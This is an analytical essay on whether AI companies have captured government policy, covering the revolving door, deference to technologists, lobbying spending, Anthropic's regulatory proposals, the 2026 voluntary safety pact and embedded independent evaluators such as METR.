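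Several prominent figures in British politics and policymaking have moved to AI labs. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* notes that George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, has joined OpenAI, and that Liam Booth-Smith, who was chief of staff to Rishi Sunak as prime minister, runs external affairs at Anthropic. Matt Clifford, the architect of Britain's AI strategy, has also joined Anthropic. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that he gave up the chair of a public research agency after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest. A critic writing for openDemocracy complained that Anthropic had gained a lobbyist with the phone number of every senior politician and official who matters. This complaint concerns relationships in Kwak's sense, but a lobbyist who can reach policymakers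 cannot necessarily change their minds.

Sunak's own case is the most instructive because money explains it less well. In October 2025 he became an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. He told the official committee on such appointments that his Microsoft salary would go to charity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK's ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic* (2025). PYMNTS reported that the committee advised him not to lobby the British government for either company for two years. In November Sunak, who had organised the first global AI Safety Summit in 2023, told the columnist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". Olson's *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (2025) describes this as a considerable softening.

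Sunak's longer record does not fit a simple story of capture. Before the summit, his government had favoured fairly light regulation. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, describes how its message shifted towards concern about AI risk after Sunak met the heads of the leading labs. If the labs influenced Sunak in 2023, they made him more worried about their products. In 2025 his position was closer to his government's original one because, he said, companies were cooperating well with the London researchers who tested their models.

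The best-known case in the EU looks more like material capture than cultural capture. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. His position changed after his financial interests did, so admiration or friendship need not have played any part.

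### Deference to technologists

The evidence about status comes mainly from politicians' public statements. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six AI oversight hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach grouped statements by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies developing it serve the nation's values and interests.

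Senators sometimes dropped the qualifications company witnesses had made. When Altman mentioned cancer and climate change at the first hearing, he said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help with either. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". One would expect this if politicians absorb conclusions from people they look up to without examining the evidence.

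Other examples are less convincing. To show senators taking up the idea of inevitability, Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Leach also cites Blumenthal's view that a pause in AI development would not happen. Blumenthal said this while comparing AI to a gold rush with no rules and too few law enforcers, so he was not arguing for leaving the industry alone.

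Leach says that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but the paper's own list of 21 witnesses places only eight solely in that industry and another five, including some of its critics, partly or formerly in it. The witnesses at a hearing on journalism included the head of Condé Nast and the heads of two media trade associations. The highest estimate of AI's value, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The study also cannot show what senators believed before the hearings, and it does not discuss cultural capture. Leach assumes that AI models only copy patterns and will never live up to their makers' promises, but if some of those promises were sound, the senators who repeated them had learned something true.

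Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, attributed Altman's friendly reception to intimate events such as a private dinner he had held for lawmakers. Her explanation combines status with relationships, and it is plausible. But a dinner is also a chance to explain things and answer questions, so lawmakers may have left better informed as well as charmed.

In August 2023, Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued more broadly that officials were handing AI policy to technologists and neglecting other kinds of expertise. He counted 22 technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee. Soon after Altman proposed licensing powerful AI models, legislators in Pennsylvania introduced a bill to study the idea.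 When Representative Ted Lieu proposed a new AI agency, he said that legislators lacked the knowledge to write the rules themselves.

Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force on giving researchers access to computing power and data. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, although the main question, whether computing costs were keeping smaller organisations out of AI, was economic. Their 104-page report devoted two paragraphs to that problem and much of the rest to designing a solution. Mittelsteadt says market research had found that computing costs were usually not a substantial barrier.

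This suggests a way to distinguish deference to status from deference to knowledge. An official who trusts engineers about how a model works is relying on real expertise. One who trusts them about labour markets or competition may be letting prestige in one field carry over to another, as in the experiments Kwak cites, or may just have nobody better to ask. Mittelsteadt grants that the government badly needs technical staff, citing a survey in which 87 percent of federal leaders reported gaps in their agencies' AI resources. He also concedes that nobody can measure the experts' influence.

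Deferring to technologists is also different from deferring to labs. The "technologists" in the essay include academics with no lab to defend, and Altman's licensing plan called for more regulation. An AI company may still benefit when legislators cannot separate its expertise from its interests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former officials who worked on preventing cybercrime, mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

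### A count from the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map industry influence more systematically. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, bribery and sponsoring research, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection they had built while following the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms and labelled only 11 articles, all from Reuters, as showing no capture.

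Ten of the instances were revolving-door cases: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Six of the ten came from the 25 articles the researchers had collected themselves, so the total partly reflects what they were already looking for.

Two people read each article separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one but not all of the same mechanisms in 44, and none of the same mechanisms in 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. Because the final counts came from this negotiation, another pair of readers might have reached quite different ones.

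The study's list has no category for group identity or status. The closest is "government adopting industry framing", which covers officials who repeat the industry's positions or consider only those, regardless of why they do so. It appeared most often alongside arguments about competitiveness, in eight articles. Birhane and colleagues call the industry's influence an emergency, but they say that their study does not measure how far capture occurs or what causes it.

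## Other explanations for industry-friendly AI policy, and proposed safeguards

An official can side with AI labs without admiring or liking anyone who works at them. Suppose a federal agency drafts a rule requiring labs to let outsiders test their most powerful models before release. The official in charge spends a year meeting with the labs, then replaces the rule with a voluntary standard. At least six explanations would fit her decision, and each implies that something different could have changed it.

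| Explanation | Why she drops the rule | What would probably change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Money | She hopes for a job at a lab, or her superiors want its donations | A better offer from the other side |
| Honest persuasion | The labs show her that existing tests are unreliable | Better tests |
| Prior ideology | She opposed such rules before she took the post | A different appointee |
| Concern about China | She fears that delays would let Chinese labs catch up | Evidence that testing causes little delay |
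| Rule-writing by firms | Her office cannot draft a technical standard, so it adopts the labs' text | Staff who can write their own |
| Cultural capture | She trusts the labs' people as peers, superiors or friends | Hearing the same case from strangers |

Kwak distinguishes self-interest from cultural capture by noting that a better offer would win over a self-interested official but not one who had absorbed the industry's outlook. But an official with a lifelong dislike of regulation would also turn down the offer, so her refusal wouldn't distinguish cultural capture from prior belief. What she said before she met the labs can help, because a prior belief should show up there. The most distinctive prediction of cultural capture is that she would have found the same argument weaker coming from a stranger, but nobody can repeat the meetings to test this.

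### Money and lobbying

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22 percent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. These sums do not include donations to political campaigns.

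Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO notes that companies differ and that some favour more oversight. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current session, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, and companies may be spending more on lobbying because they expect legislators to act against them. Firms that could count on officials' sympathy would have less need to increase their spending. But lobbying budgets also pay for the repeated meetings that build the relationships Kwak describes, so a rise in spending is also consistent with cultural capture.

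### Persuasion by evidence

If labs win by honest persuasion, one would expect the industry to give officials at least as much evidence as its opponents do. This should be visible in the written comments that anyone can send to an American agency. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, then used language models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited.

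Tran and colleagues tested for "information capture", in which firms gain control by flooding an agency with technical material, and found little support for the idea that comments alone achieve this. Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

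Their result is also some evidence against the theory of honest persuasion, though it does not refute it. Their business category covers far more than frontier labs. Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, so companies may rely on them to make the documented case. Citation counts also don't show whether the evidence was good or whether any official found it convincing. Labs may present their best evidence in private, and public comments may not matter much. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

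### Ideology and China

Some officials needed no persuading to oppose AI regulation. David Sacks, for example, was a venture capitalist before he joined the White House, and his dislike of AI regulation could easily predate any lobbying by the labs. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) attributes to President Trump the view that AI needs no regulation. If a president holds that view and appoints people who share it, light rules will follow whether or not the appointees socialize with lab executives. Kwak allows for the same effect in finance.

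Concern about China is harder to classify, because the industry promotes it and many policymakers sincerely share it. Birhane and colleagues found that national interest was one of the three arguments most often used to justify industry-friendly policy in the news articles they studied, alongside red tape and the claim that regulation stifles innovation. An argument can be useful to companies without officials having got it from them. A better test is whether officials keep to it when it costs the industry money. Some do, including Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, who oppose supplying Chinese data centres with advanced American chips even though Nvidia would benefit from the sales. Anthropic agrees with the senators, however, so they are not defying the whole industry.

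### Firms that write the rules

In September 2026 the columnist Timothy Carney proposed a blunter explanation. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that no capture is necessary because big business is "the father of the regulations". R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from a free-market think tank, likewise argues that established AI companies are often the authors of regulation, because lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate. (It calls the result a textbook case of capture, so the two disagree about the word more than about what happens.)

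This explanation is easier to check than one based on officials' private sympathies, because anyone can compare a company's draft with the law that eventually passes. Anthropic has said that it proposed an early version of an exemption in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. In October 2026 the company was circulating its own federal bill. According to a Politico report quoted in Merchant's *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

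But a matching text shows only how the words got into the law, not why legislators accepted them. In the invented case, the official might adopt the labs' standard because her office has no engineers, because she thinks the standard is good, or because she is in awe of the people who wrote it.

### Weak rules or strict ones?

Some people who accuse AI companies of capture think the companies obtain weak rules that leave the public exposed. Others think they obtain strict rules that only large companies can afford to follow, which is closer to the capture Stigler described.

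Sacks made the second accusation in October 2025, in response to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

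A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a longer reply that did not mention Sacks by name, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said the company would prefer a single federal standard but had supported SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. The law makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

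The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, since a law can't burden companies it doesn't cover. It is a weaker answer to the wider charge, because Anthropic helped shape a law that applies to itself and its main competitors, and a company can do that for selfish reasons, public-spirited ones or both. Sacks's accusation also doesn't fit cultural capture well, because he described a deliberate strategy of frightening people, which could work even if no official liked or admired Anthropic.

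The argument resumed in the summer of 2026. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that in August Amodei endorsed a central regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for labs to slow the improvement of their models and acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf welcomes regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on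 top* (Doescher, 2026) goes further and argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly.

A joint slowdown raised a legal problem, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies wanted protection from competition. The Associated Press described Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for talks about safety, and reported that Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Some legislators were more receptive than the administration, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to put an exemption into the annual defence bill.

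Later that month the White House and the labs agreed on a much lighter arrangement. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies accepted voluntary standards, including independent audits, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By October, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) was describing a national system in which the leading companies governed themselves.

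Both accusations can be true of the same law, which could impose enough paperwork to discourage small companies and still give the government too little power over large ones. Merchant calls Anthropic's draft bill "remarkably self-serving", and critics of weak rules would object to a term like its high threshold for blocking a model. But an accuser has to say which effect a particular rule has, because if strict rules, weak rules and no rules all count as proof of capture, no policy could refute the accusation.

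### Does conflict count against capture?

AI companies disagree with one another in public, and the federal government's ban on Anthropic's tools is strong evidence against capture by that company.

Such conflicts do not rule out influence by the industry as a whole. Banks also competed with one another, and regulators still loosened the rules for them. Officials can quarrel with every company and still accept assumptions that all the companies share, such as that engineers should decide how to test a model. The issues to examine for this kind of capture are therefore those on which rival labs agree and the public might reasonably want something else.

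Two episodes from September 2026 fit that description. In the first, several lab leaders favoured a coordinated slowdown, but the administration dismissed the exemption that would have allowed it. A captured government would probably have granted the exemption, unless it had absorbed from the industry a general belief in racing ahead. In the second, the same companies accepted voluntary standards, which suited them better than binding ones would have. This looks more like industry influence, but Trump's own dislike of regulation explains it at least as well.

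### What Kwak would do about it

Kwak thinks that removing the human element from officials' dealings with an industry is neither feasible nor desirable. Friendly contact helps regulators learn. In another chapter of the same volume, Nolan McCarty suggests that an agency gets more useful information from firms whose preferences are close to its own. Kwak's proposals mostly adapt measures against material capture.

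Longer bans on former officials lobbying their old agencies would address group identity, because if fewer regulators became lobbyists, the rest would be less likely to see the two jobs as stages of the same career. Bans would also keep regulators' old friends out of some meetings. But agencies already struggle to hire technical staff for AI, and longer bans could make this much harder, since engineers may refuse a government job that limits what they can do next. The bans also would not cover former officials whose jobs at labs involve no lobbying.

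Other proposals try to balance relationships instead of weakening them. A public advocate would represent consumers or the general public in an agency's proceedings. Tripartism, proposed by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives a non-governmental group full access to the regulatory process and the right to take action over violations itself. Officials would then see their critics as regularly as they see the industry. The group could also be captured, and having several groups compete for the role is meant to reduce that risk. This safeguard would be harder to rely on in AI policy, since some nonprofits in the field depend on donors who have also invested in labs.

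Outside review brings in people with different loyalties. Kwak suggests the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that examines rules from many agencies and so has no single industry to identify with. He also suggests academic advisers, who could counter the influence of status by showing officials that prestigious experts disagree. His own example shows that expert dissent can fail to change policy. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. A Fed vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and policy did not change.

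Varied recruitment would make it less likely that everyone in an agency identifies with the same people. An official devil's advocate would force colleagues to defend their views with evidence. Some experimental evidence supports this second safeguard. When people playing plaintiffs and defendants had to list the weaknesses in their own cases, the usual bias in their own favour disappeared and they settled more easily. But those participants had a single dispute to resolve, whereas an agency's staff can get used to the devil's advocate and stop listening.

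Many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that targeted remedies against industry influence were largely unworkable. Kwak is only a little more hopeful, and expects cultural capture to be harder to guard against than traditional capture. Still, one measure he proposes, a second source of expertise, would help whether officials were overly impressed by the labs, short of staff or hearing only one side, so a government could adopt it without first settling which explanation is right.

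### Embedded assessors

The labs have started to provide one such source. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

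In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) announced agreements the following month with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is not entirely reassuring, given what happened at the New York Fed. Embedded assessors work on highly technical questions at very prestigious companies, beside people who probably have similar training and interests. Those are most of the conditions under which Kwak expects cultural capture. Assessors also rely on the companies for access, so they may soften a criticism to protect that access, even if they have no sympathy for the company. An assessor who absorbed a lab's outlook could do more harm than a lobbyist, because policymakers would treat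 the assessor's report as independent.

Early evidence, however, suggests that METR is willing to contradict its host, Anthropic, in public. In November it published a review saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A separate METR assessment that month estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers could not check much of the basis for that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

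These reports came out within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and staff may take longer than that to identify with a host. METR now has agreements with two rival labs, so it could rotate its staff, as the New York Fed tries to do. Rotation would also let them compare the two companies.
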